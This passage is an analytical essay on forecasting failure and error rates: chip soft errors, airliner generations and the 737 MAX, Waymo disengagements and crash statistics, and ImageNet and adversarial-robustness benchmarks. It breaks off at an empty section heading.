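Shivakumar, Kistler and colleagues (2002), in *Modeling the Effect of Technology Trends on the Soft Error Rate*, forecast that soft errors in a processor's logic would increase by nine orders of magnitude between 1992 and 2011, from about $10^{-7}$ to about 100 failures per billion hours. At the starting rate, a million chips would together have one such error in about a million years. At the final rate, a single chip would have one about every 1,100 years, and a data centre with 10,000 chips would have one about every six weeks.

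There was no useful series of past errors to extrapolate, so the forecast came from physics. It used an existing formula, fitted to 600-nanometre chips, in which the error rate is proportional to

$$F A \exp\left(-\frac{Q_{\text{crit}}}{Q_s}\right).$$

$F$ is the flow of neutrons and $A$ is the sensitive area of the circuit. $Q_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest charge that causes an error, and $Q_s$ measures how much charge the circuit collects from a strike. Both charges fall as transistors shrink, but in logic $Q_{\text{crit}}$ falls much faster. If their ratio drops from 20 to 4, for example, the exponential grows by a factor of about nine million, whereas shrinking a transistor from 600 to 50 nanometres reduces its area by a factor of only 144.

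However, the exponential can never exceed 1. Once $Q_{\text{crit}}$ is close to $Q_s$, lowering it further raises the exponential only a little, and the shrinking area starts to reduce the error rate. Memory cells had already reached this stage, and in the simulations their error rate per cell drifted downwards. The formula used to forecast a steep rise therefore also implied that the rise would end.

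A stray pulse in a logic circuit also has to reach a latch, a small storage circuit, just as the latch is recording its input. Shivakumar and colleagues gave the probability of this as

$$\frac{d-w}{c}$$

for a pulse of length $d$, a recording window of length $w$ and a clock cycle of length $c$, as long as the result is between 0 and 1. Take a pulse of 50 picoseconds and a window of 20. The chance is 3% at a clock speed of 1 GHz, about 10% at 3.5 GHz and 28% at 9.3 GHz.

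The last two speeds follow from the study's assumptions. Shivakumar and colleagues took transistor sizes and voltages from the industry's 1999 roadmap and considered designs with 6 to 16 gate delays per clock cycle. By their rule of thumb, a gate delay at 50 nanometres is 18 picoseconds, so the slowest design, with 16 delays per cycle, would run at 3.5 GHz and the fastest, with 6, at 9.3 GHz. Their most alarming result was for the fastest design, in which errors in logic would outnumber those in latches and come within two orders of magnitude of those in unprotected memory.

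Later measurements agree with part of the forecast. *Impact of Technology Scaling on the Combinational Logic Soft Error* gives results for 40-, 28- and 20-nanometre chips exposed to alpha particles. The error rate per logic gate fell from one generation to the next, but more slowly than the rate for latches, so logic errors grew relative to latch errors. At 500 MHz, errors in an average-sized logic circuit were about 10% of latch errors at 40 nanometres and 20% at 20 nanometres.

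These tests can only partly check the forecast, because they begin just after its last generation and because Shivakumar and colleagues left out alpha particles, which come from radioactive impurities in chips and their packaging. The results show that the error rate per gate was no longer rising, but not how steeply it had risen before.

Much of the forecast seems to have depended on clock speed. Earlier experiments had found that errors in logic increase in proportion to clock speed, while errors in latches do not. On that basis, logic errors, measured at 10% of latch errors at 40 nanometres, would rise to about 190% at 9.3 GHz but only 70% at 3.5 GHz. Logic would have overtaken latches on schedule if clock speeds had kept rising. At 20 nanometres the same calculation gives 140% at 3.5 GHz, and *From MOSFETs to FinFETs* cites results in which logic errors may exceed memory errors at gigahertz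 speeds. This rough calculation suggests that the forecast was right about the growing importance of logic, but that the change came later than predicted.

A new transistor design then lowered error rates further. In a FinFET, current flows through a thin raised fin with the gate wrapped around it, and the fin collects less charge from a particle strike than a flat transistor does. Intel adopted the design in its 22-nanometre generation, and in 2012 its engineers reported 1.5 to 4 times fewer errors from cosmic radiation and over 10 times fewer from alpha particles. Chipmakers wanted FinFETs mainly because they leak less current, and leakage had stopped clock speeds from rising.

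Users see fewer errors than radiation causes because the hardware corrects some of them. Error-correcting codes store extra check bits with each group of data bits, often eight for every 64, so the hardware can find and repair any single flipped bit in the group. A failure then requires at least two flips in the same group before the hardware repairs the first. Intel and other manufacturers were protecting their processors' built-in memory this way before 2002. Protecting logic takes more chip area or power, or slows the chip more, than protecting memory.

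Evidence against a steep rise already existed when the forecast came out. Shivakumar and colleagues cited work by Seifert and colleagues, who found that both logic and memory had become less sensitive to alpha particles over several generations of Alpha processors. They also listed effects that their model left out, including stray pulses that have no effect because another input already determines a gate's output. They wanted to persuade engineers to work on protecting logic. A forecast like that can fail because people act on it, but the warning probably had little to do with the stall in clock speeds or the adoption of the FinFET.

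### Four generations of jet airliner

Airliners have a longer record of actual failures. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides passenger and cargo jets into four generations by cockpit and control technology. The rates below are ten-year averages of fatal accidents per million flights.

| Generation | First in service | Main change | Latest rate | Ten years ending |
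|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | about 2008 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation computers | 0.14 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire | 0.04 | 2025 |

In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass on the pilot's commands and can refuse manoeuvres that would make the aircraft lose control.

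The rate fell by 55%, then 87%, then 71%. Extrapolating the first drop gives 0.50 for generation 3, over three times the actual rate. Extrapolating the average of the first two drops gives 0.033 for generation 4, close to the actual 0.04. But nobody could have made that second forecast when generation 4 entered service in 1988, because the generation 3 figure it uses comes from flights made between 2016 and 2025.

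Comparing rates from different periods also exaggerates what the new designs achieved. Pilot training, regulation and airlines' handling of safety problems improved over the same decades, as Airbus points out. Generation 2's rate comes from a period that ended 17 years before generation 3's, so part of the gap between them is not due to the aircraft. Generations 3 and 4 can be compared over the same ten years, although different airlines may fly them in different conditions.

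Accident rates by cause are better evidence that the technology helped. Navigation displays and terrain warnings help pilots avoid flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the rate of such accidents was 87% lower in generation 3 than in generation 2. Fly-by-wire protects against loss of control in flight, and the rate of those accidents was 91% lower in generation 4 than in generation 3. Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights in 2025.

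Airbus expects the overall accident rate to keep falling as airlines replace older aircraft. Generation 4 made 59% of all flights in 2025. At current rates, that mix of aircraft has about 0.08 fatal accidents per million flights, and a fleet of only generation 4 aircraft would have 0.04. This forecast is safer than extrapolating to a fifth generation because it requires no new invention, only that airlines buy more aircraft whose record they already know.

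That record still contains few accidents. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts generation 4's total at 293 million flights by the end of 2025. If about 150 million of those took place in the past ten years, a rate of 0.04 per million flights means about six fatal accidents. Airbus left out the June 2025 crash of an Air India Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including it would raise the rate by about a sixth.

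### The 737 MAX

Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives the number of fatal hull losses for each generation of the 737. A fatal hull loss is an accident that kills someone and destroys the aircraft or damages it beyond repair. The original 737-100 and -200 had 51, or 0.87 per million departures. The -300, -400 and -500 had 21, or 0.27 per million, and the Next Generation models that followed had 11, or 0.08 per million. The rate fell by about 70% each time, a smoother trend than in most of the cost data. Another drop of that size would have given the next model, the 737 MAX, a rate of about 0.024.

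The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board, and regulators then grounded the aircraft around the world.

The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing added a control function called MCAS, which moved the tail to bring the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

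The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also blames wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond, production pressure and weak FAA oversight. Boeing had removed references to MCAS from the material it gave pilots.

The trend in past accident rates contained no information about MCAS, because earlier passenger 737s didn't have it. Most of the improvements that had made each generation safer were still there, but MCAS created a new way to crash, and at first this added risk outweighed the improvements.

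The MAX's accident rate has changed a lot since then, mostly because the number of flights has changed. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2019) covers the period up to the first crash, the *Statistical Summary 2020* (2021) adds the second, and the *2024 Statistical Summary* and the 2026 edition follow the aircraft after its return to service. Dividing the number of crashes by the published rate gives the approximate number of flights. The last column gives the 95% interval, assuming crashes happen independently and at a constant rate.

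| Data to the end of | Fatal hull losses | Flights (millions) | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | 0.20 | 4.90 | 0.12–27 |
| 2020 | 2 | 0.28 | 7.12 | 0.86–26 |
| 2024 | 2 | 4.9 | 0.41 | 0.05–1.5 |
| 2025 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.03–1.0 |

At the end of 2020, the MAX's lifetime crash rate was about 80 times its predecessor's. Five years later it was about three times its predecessor's, though the number of MAX crashes had not changed. The lifetime rate also combines flights made with the original MCAS and flights made after Boeing changed it to compare two sensors.

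One crash was weak evidence that the trend had broken. If the MAX had been as safe as the Next Generation models, the chance of at least one fatal hull loss in its first 200,000 flights would have been about 1 in 60. But Boeing lists more than thirty types of aircraft, so one of them could well have an early accident by chance. The Airbus A350 has a lifetime rate of 0.46, higher than the MAX's current figure, because of a single accident, a collision with a smaller plane on a Tokyo runway. Two MAX crashes within 280,000 flights were much harder to attribute to chance, since the probability under the same assumption was about 1 in 4,000.

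The cause of the first 737 MAX crash was more informative than the number of crashes. In December 2018, before the second crash, the FAA estimated that a fleet of 4,800 MAX aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if the fault wasn't fixed, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). House committee chair Peter DeFazio said similar analyses for other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer. The FAA had already issued a safety directive about the fault in November, FlightGlobal reported, and it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a permanent fix.

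The FAA foresaw more crashes but greatly underestimated how soon they would come. If each aircraft makes about 1,500 flights a year, the FAA's estimate of 15.4 accidents works out to roughly 0.05 per million flights. The MAX made only about 80,000 more flights before its grounding. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash during those flights was less than half a percent.

The estimate depended heavily on how pilots would react. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). By then two crews had faced the fault in service, on the same Lion Air aircraft on consecutive days. The first landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the second crashed. Two crews are far too few to establish a failure rate, but their experience was a reason to doubt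 the FAA's figure. If half of all crews had failed to respond correctly, and the rest of the calculation had stayed the same, the forecast would have been about 770 accidents.

Boeing had an even earlier warning in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. That test was better evidence of how safe the MAX would be than the 83 fatal hull losses of earlier 737s.

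Since returning to service, the MAX has made about 7.1 million flights without a fatal hull loss. This record shows only, with 95% confidence, that its rate of such losses is below about 0.42 per million flights. To show that it is at least as safe as the Next Generation models, it would need a total of about 37 million flights without a fatal hull loss, which would take about twelve more years at its 2025 pace of 2.5 million flights a year.

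## Driverless cars: from disengagements to crash rates

The public reliability record of driverless cars began in 2014, when California started its programme for testing them on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. A forecaster can now extrapolate from the first few years of that record and check the result against what happened later.

The record counts disengagements, the moments when a human takes over from the software. In September 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined these as cases where the technology failed and the autonomous mode switched off, or where the test driver had to take control immediately for safety. Companies had to report disengagements once a year and collisions within 10 days, according to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021). They gave only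 monthly totals of disengagements until December 2017, and exact dates after that.

### Extending the line

Dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gives the average distance between takeovers. Waymo (2019), Alphabet's driverless car company, reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018. The previous year's figure was about 5,600 miles, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), so the distance almost doubled.

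Edwin Olson gave the name "Moore's law for self-driving vehicles" to a forecast that extends this kind of doubling until the cars match human drivers. If $M$ is the current distance between disengagements, $D$ is the doubling time and $H$ is the distance a human drives between accidents, the cars catch up after

$$t = D\log_2\frac{H}{M}.$$

*What do California disengagement reports tell us?* also gives rough rates for American drivers: a minor collision every 100,000 miles, an accident reported to police every 500,000 and a death every 80 million. Those benchmarks are 3.2, 5.5 and 12.8 doublings from Waymo's 11,017 miles. If we count from June 2018, the middle of the reporting year, the line reaches them in these years.

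| Doubling time | Minor collisions | Police-reported accidents | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2021 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 18 months | 2023 | 2026 | 2037 |
| 24 months | 2024 | 2029 | 2044 |

The dates depend heavily on the doubling time, and two annual figures are a poor basis for estimating it. Each six months added to the doubling time delays the last date by more than six years.

The annual doubling stopped within three years. If it had continued, Waymo's cars would have gone about 44,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 and 88,000 in 2021. They went about 30,000 in 2020 and only about 7,900 in 2021, when the number of disengagements rose from 21 to 292. Waymo attributed the increase to a new vehicle. An analyst quoted in Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *California DMV stats reveal autonomous driving safety efforts* pointed to San Francisco, where traffic was denser and Waymo had done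 much more of its testing that year.

Forecasts that reached only to the next disengagement, rather than to 2031, had worked better. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) fitted reliability growth models, including Duane's learning curve, to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, the models forecast the distance to the next one. Most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers corrected each model using its own past errors. Four of the corrected models roughly agreed on a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

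### What the cars did without a driver

Waymo now runs a taxi service with nobody behind the wheel, so its crash rate can replace the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about 182 in total. That rate is 82% lower than the human benchmark of 3.77 per million, which would have meant 841 more crashes over the same distance.

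The Waymo figures come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas. They cover only passenger vehicles on surface streets and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower. The adjustment widens the gap but can't account for most of it.

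Differences between cities come mostly from human drivers' crash rates. Waymo's rate ranged from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The overall percentage could therefore change just because Waymo expanded faster in one city than in another.

An outside study supports the general finding. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

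With annual doubling, the 2018 line put Waymo level with humans on police-reported accidents in 2023, which turned out to be a reasonable date. But the actual disengagement figure for 2021 was about a sixtieth of that human benchmark. A forecaster who updated the line with the 2021 figure, still assuming annual doubling, would have moved the date to 2027 and made the forecast worse.

Waymo's successive analyses don't show much of a trend either. In 2023, the first analysis limited to driverless miles found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The reduction was 73% at about 22 million miles, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. Waymo reported 82% at 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The early differences mean little because the cities and methods changed over time.

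Because these totals are cumulative, they could hide a recent improvement. An older version of Waymo's analysis, with data up to December 2025, reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human rate of 3.90. Subtracting its totals from the latest ones leaves about 61 crashes in the 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026, or 0.6 per million. If Waymo did not revise the earlier counts, that is about 83% below the human rate for those miles, barely better than the 82% in the older version.

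Other drivers may be part of the reason. Waymo's injury crashes included 88 front-to-rear collisions between vehicles, 48% fewer than the benchmark, and 15 crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. A car that drove perfectly would still sometimes be hit from behind, so a crash rate that counts crashes regardless of fault has an error floor above zero.

### Why disengagements misled

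Most disengagements would not have ended in a crash. If a fraction $q$ of them would have, then

$$\text{crash rate} = q \times \text{disengagement rate}.$$

The forecast compared human accidents directly with disengagements, which assumes that every disengagement would have caused a crash ($q = 1$). If only one in 100 would have, Waymo's 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018 meant about 1.1 million miles per crash. That is better than the benchmark for police-reported accidents, and it makes every date in the table earlier by 6.6 doublings. Nobody knew the value of $q$, and it could have changed over time.

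Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give reasons why the relationship between disengagements and crashes would change. Drivers may take over unnecessarily because they don't trust the car on an unfamiliar road, and they may miss a danger that passes without consequence. As the car improves, its driver may trust it more and pay less attention. The disengagement rate could then fall partly because drivers were missing more problems.

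Companies also had some control over which disengagements they reported and where they tested. For the first half of one year, Apple counted every type of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings. It then counted only significant ones and reported much better numbers. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in self-driving cars quoted in Stanford CIS's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy*, said that a company wanting to look good could "do a ton of easy freeway miles in California" and do its real testing elsewhere.

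General Motors' Cruise shows how little the disengagement ranking meant. It reported about 41,700 miles per disengagement in 2021, five times Waymo's figure. One of its cars later dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and GM closed the company in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

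The defence of using disengagements is that little else was available. Claims Journal (2020) called the California figures selective but the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. The Robot Report likewise called them the best information available, despite the companies' objections. Collision reports existed, but Zhao and colleagues considered accidents too rare to reveal a trend. They thought forecasts of disengagements were useful for planning road tests, but objected to using them to decide whether a car was safe. That seems right, because we still lack the value of $q$, even if people had no better series to extrapolate.

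### The freeway suspension

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident on Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said the construction incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

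Crash rates don't count an incident without a collision, however dangerous it was for the workers behind the barriers. They leave out other failures too, such as when a driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. The 82% figure also can't be used to judge freeway safety, because its human benchmark excludes freeways.

The construction incidents also followed similar ones on May 18, after which the department had restricted Waymo and the company had taken corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Reliability growth depends on fixes that work, and those steps did not prevent a recurrence. The three cars at Burlingame also made the same mistake at the same closure. Cars running the same software can share a fault, so their failures are not independent, although the usual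 calculations for rare events assume they are.

### How many miles would prove a low death rate

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Suppose deaths occur at random at a rate of $p$ per mile. The chance of none in $n$ miles is about $e^{-pn}$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$, the cars must go far enough without a death for that chance to fall to 5%:

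$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The report's human benchmark was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the requirement is 275 million miles without a death. It rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 5 billion miles to show the difference. Over that distance they would have about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers, and a count of 43 typically varies by six or seven through chance alone. Cars with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion miles, with roughly six deaths.

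Kalra and Paddock concluded that test fleets could not cover such distances before companies put the cars on sale. Waymo began carrying passengers first and accumulated most of its miles that way. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million needed to pass the test. At the human benchmark rate, that distance would produce about three deaths. The benchmark is a national average that includes freeways and country roads, so the right figure for city streets may be different.

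We can already learn a lot about less extreme events from current mileage. Waymo's cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 58 implied by the benchmark. Allowing for chance, that is a reduction of at least 85%. This implies a similar reduction in deaths only if serious crashes involving Waymos are about as likely to be fatal as those involving human drivers.

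Other evidence can reduce the distance required. An assessor who is already 90% sure that a car meets a much stricter target needs only 69 million miles without a death, according to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. That confidence might come from simulations, or from checks on a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop. But it has to be justified, because misplaced confidence can be dangerous, as the FAA's was about how pilots would handle the 737 MAX.

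These calculations assume the car stays the same. Zhao and colleagues point out that an update can make a car less reliable even when the long-run trend is improving, and that a model fitted to past failures won't reflect the change until the next failure. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, a single software version would have to run for about 16 months without a death to pass Kalra and Paddock's test on its own record.

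## Image classifiers under ordinary and adversarial tests

Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, can be given nearly the same test every year. This makes their error rates easier to compare across generations than the crash rates of driverless cars, which depend on the streets the cars drive on. Researchers have tracked both ordinary errors, which are mistakes on normal photographs, and adversarial errors, which are mistakes on pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool the program. Ordinary errors fell quickly until faults in the tests limited further gains. Adversarial errors have fallen much more slowly and are still common.

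### Eight years of ImageNet

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest that began in 2010. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested the programs on photographs whose labels they kept secret. A photograph of a desk may show a lamp, a mouse and a keyboard but have only one label, so each program could make five guesses per photograph. The top-5 error is the share of photographs whose label is not among the five guesses. The table gives the winner's top-5 error for each year, excluding entries trained on extra images.

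| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% |

The winners of 2010 and 2011 used visual features that people had designed, such as descriptions of edges and textures. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features from the photographs. The runner-up that year used the older methods and had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The older methods had stopped improving, and the whole drop in error in 2012 came from replacing them.

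An exponential extrapolation from the first two contests would have predicted an error rate of 23.6% for 2012 and about 15% for 2017, nearly seven times the actual 2017 rate. Between 2011 and 2015, the error rate fell by an average of 39% a year. Extrapolating from that trend would have given a 2017 prediction of 1.3%, which was too low, since the actual rate was 1.7 times as high.

The curve levelled off more sharply in percentage points than in relative terms. The winning error fell by 3.1 points in 2015 and by only 0.6 and 0.7 points in the next two years, but those last two drops were still 16% and 25% of the previous year's error. Over the full period the error fell by about 30% a year. The trend was fairly steady, even with the break in 2012. On Farmer and Lafond's measure of how erratic a trend is, the yearly changes have a spread of about 0.2, between their figures for solar panels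 (0.15) and hard disks (0.32).

The organisers ended the ImageNet contest after 2017, when 29 of the 38 teams had errors below 5%. Researchers kept using ImageNet but mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows a single guess. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took the best scores from Papers with Code, a public collection of test results. Top-1 accuracy reached 91.0% in 2022, and no later entry beat it.

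### Wrong labels as an error floor

Some of the remaining 9% comes from wrong labels in the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag pictures with doubtful labels and paid people to check them. The algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for most published scores. The checkers found that 2,916 of the flagged pictures had wrong labels, or 5.8% of the whole set. The real number is probably higher, because nobody checked the pictures that the algorithm did not flag.

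Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the same set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, allowing more than one correct answer per picture. Models proposed labels and people judged which ones fitted. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the remaining pictures were dropped because none of their labels fitted. The original ImageNet label was among the accepted ones about 90% of the time, and the best models of 2020 chose an accepted label slightly more often. Recent improvements also looked smaller on the new labels than on the old ones, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from learning the original labellers' habits.

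Wrong labels slow down a trend well before it reaches the floor. Suppose a share $w$ of the labels is wrong, a model's true error rate is $e$, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. Its measured error is then

$$e(1-w) + w.$$

If 6% of a test set's labels are wrong, a model with a true error of 5% has a measured error of 10.7%. If its successor halves the true error, the measured error falls by only 22%, to 8.35%. A forecaster who didn't know about the wrong labels would conclude that progress was slowing.

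Measured error can fall below the floor the formula implies. The 2017 winner's top-5 error was well below 6%, partly because a wrong label often names something similar to the right answer or something else in the photograph, so five guesses may include both the wrong label and the right answer. A model can also match wrong labels by learning the labellers' habits.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, is closer to a true limit. Northcutt and colleagues found 54 wrong labels among its 10,000 test pictures. The best accuracy in Bunzel's data rose from 99.37% in 2019 to 99.5%, or about 50 mistakes. At that level, the test can't show whether a newer model is better.

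### Pictures altered to fool the model

Under attack, CIFAR-10 is still far from solved. In the standard version of the test, an attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, which people usually don't notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit. For a model $f$, a picture $x$ with label $y$ counts as correct only if

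$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \max_i|\delta_i| \le \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

Nobody can try every change to a picture, so testers run an attack and count the pictures the model still classifies correctly. The score is an upper limit, because a better attack can only lower it. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, uses a combination of four attacks called AutoAttack and replaces a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. One model from 2021 scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, but 64.20% when testers also used pictures altered to fool the model it was based on.

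On RobustBench, a classifier with ordinary training gets 94.78% of unaltered pictures right, but none under attack. The most successful remedy is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout training and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. Madry and colleagues introduced the modern form of this method in 2017, and their model gets 44.04% of pictures right under attack.

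Some of the early robustness scores were calculated retrospectively, after AutoAttack came out in 2020 and researchers used it to rescore older models. Two defences published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 had robust accuracies below 0.3% under AutoAttack, although their designers had reported better results against weaker attacks. A forecaster who relied on the figures available in 2019 would have extrapolated from scores that reflected the weakness of the attacks as well as the strength of the models.

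Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered pictures, a loss that a forecast of robust accuracy alone leaves out. RobustBench's current leader misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered pictures, more than twelve times as many as the best ordinary model. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. On unaltered pictures, the robust models' accuracy was on average 12 points below that of the best ordinary model. The gap was 7.6 points when each was compared with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, so about a third of the 12 points came from using weaker designs.

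### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest to forecast the best published results on four AI tests: robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the MATH set of competition problems, the MMLU exam questions, and Something Something v2, which tests whether models can recognise actions in short videos. Forecasters had to predict the best result on each test as of June 30 in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

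Steinhardt ran the contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people took part. Each test had a \$5,000 prize pool covering all four dates, so the average payout was only about \$20 per person per question. Participants gave a probability for each range of outcomes, and Hypermind paid them by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people can expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe.

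| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a forecast could be, which may partly explain the misses. Progress was slower than forecast only on robust accuracy. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties lagged.

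The contrast depended on the timing of one result. Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%, and its results came out on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been one day earlier, MATH would have been about 6 points below its forecast, a bigger shortfall than the one for robust accuracy.

The 66.6% robustness record was set in March 2021, so forecasters had expected almost 4 points of progress in ten months, and there was none. But the 2021 model that first scored 71.28% would have beaten the forecast if it had kept that score under the stronger attack.

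Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed the next deadline for MATH and MMLU only. Steinhardt's own forecasts, made in July 2022, did well. The MATH result of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of the predicted range, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Hypermind forecasters adjusted after their earlier surprise on MATH and got it about right this time, but their MMLU forecasts were again far too low.

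### Robust accuracy after 2022

For the later deadlines, a trend line can replace the forecasters' predictions. Between Madry's model in June 2017 and the record of March 2021, the robust error rate (100% minus robust accuracy) fell from 56.0% to 33.4%, or about 13% a year. Extending that exponential decline gives the forecasts below.

| End of June | Extrapolated from March 2021 | Best published result |
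|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 71.8% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 75.4% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 78.6% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 81.3% | 75.0% |

The trend line predicted lower error than was observed every time, but nearly all of the gap arose in the first year. After the pause, robust error fell by about 11% a year until mid-2024, close to its earlier pace. The improvement came in February 2023, when researchers trained a model on 50 million synthetic images from a better image generator and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. The Hypermind forecast for June 2022 came true about seven months late.

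Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the 2024 record of 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). RobustBench still ranks their model first, as does *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026). The second-place model, a modified version of theirs, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a tailored attack lowered that to 73.10%.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 entries run only to 2024, so an unchanged leader doesn't prove that progress has stopped. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented at a 2025 conference, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% for a model that the leaderboard doesn't list. They replaced the usual network, a WideResNet, with a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. The new design accounted for little of the gain.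 A smaller transformer with a standard amount of training scored 71.31%, barely above the 71.07% they were trying to beat. The other 3.7 points came from a larger model and five times as many passes through the training data.

### A plateau near 90%

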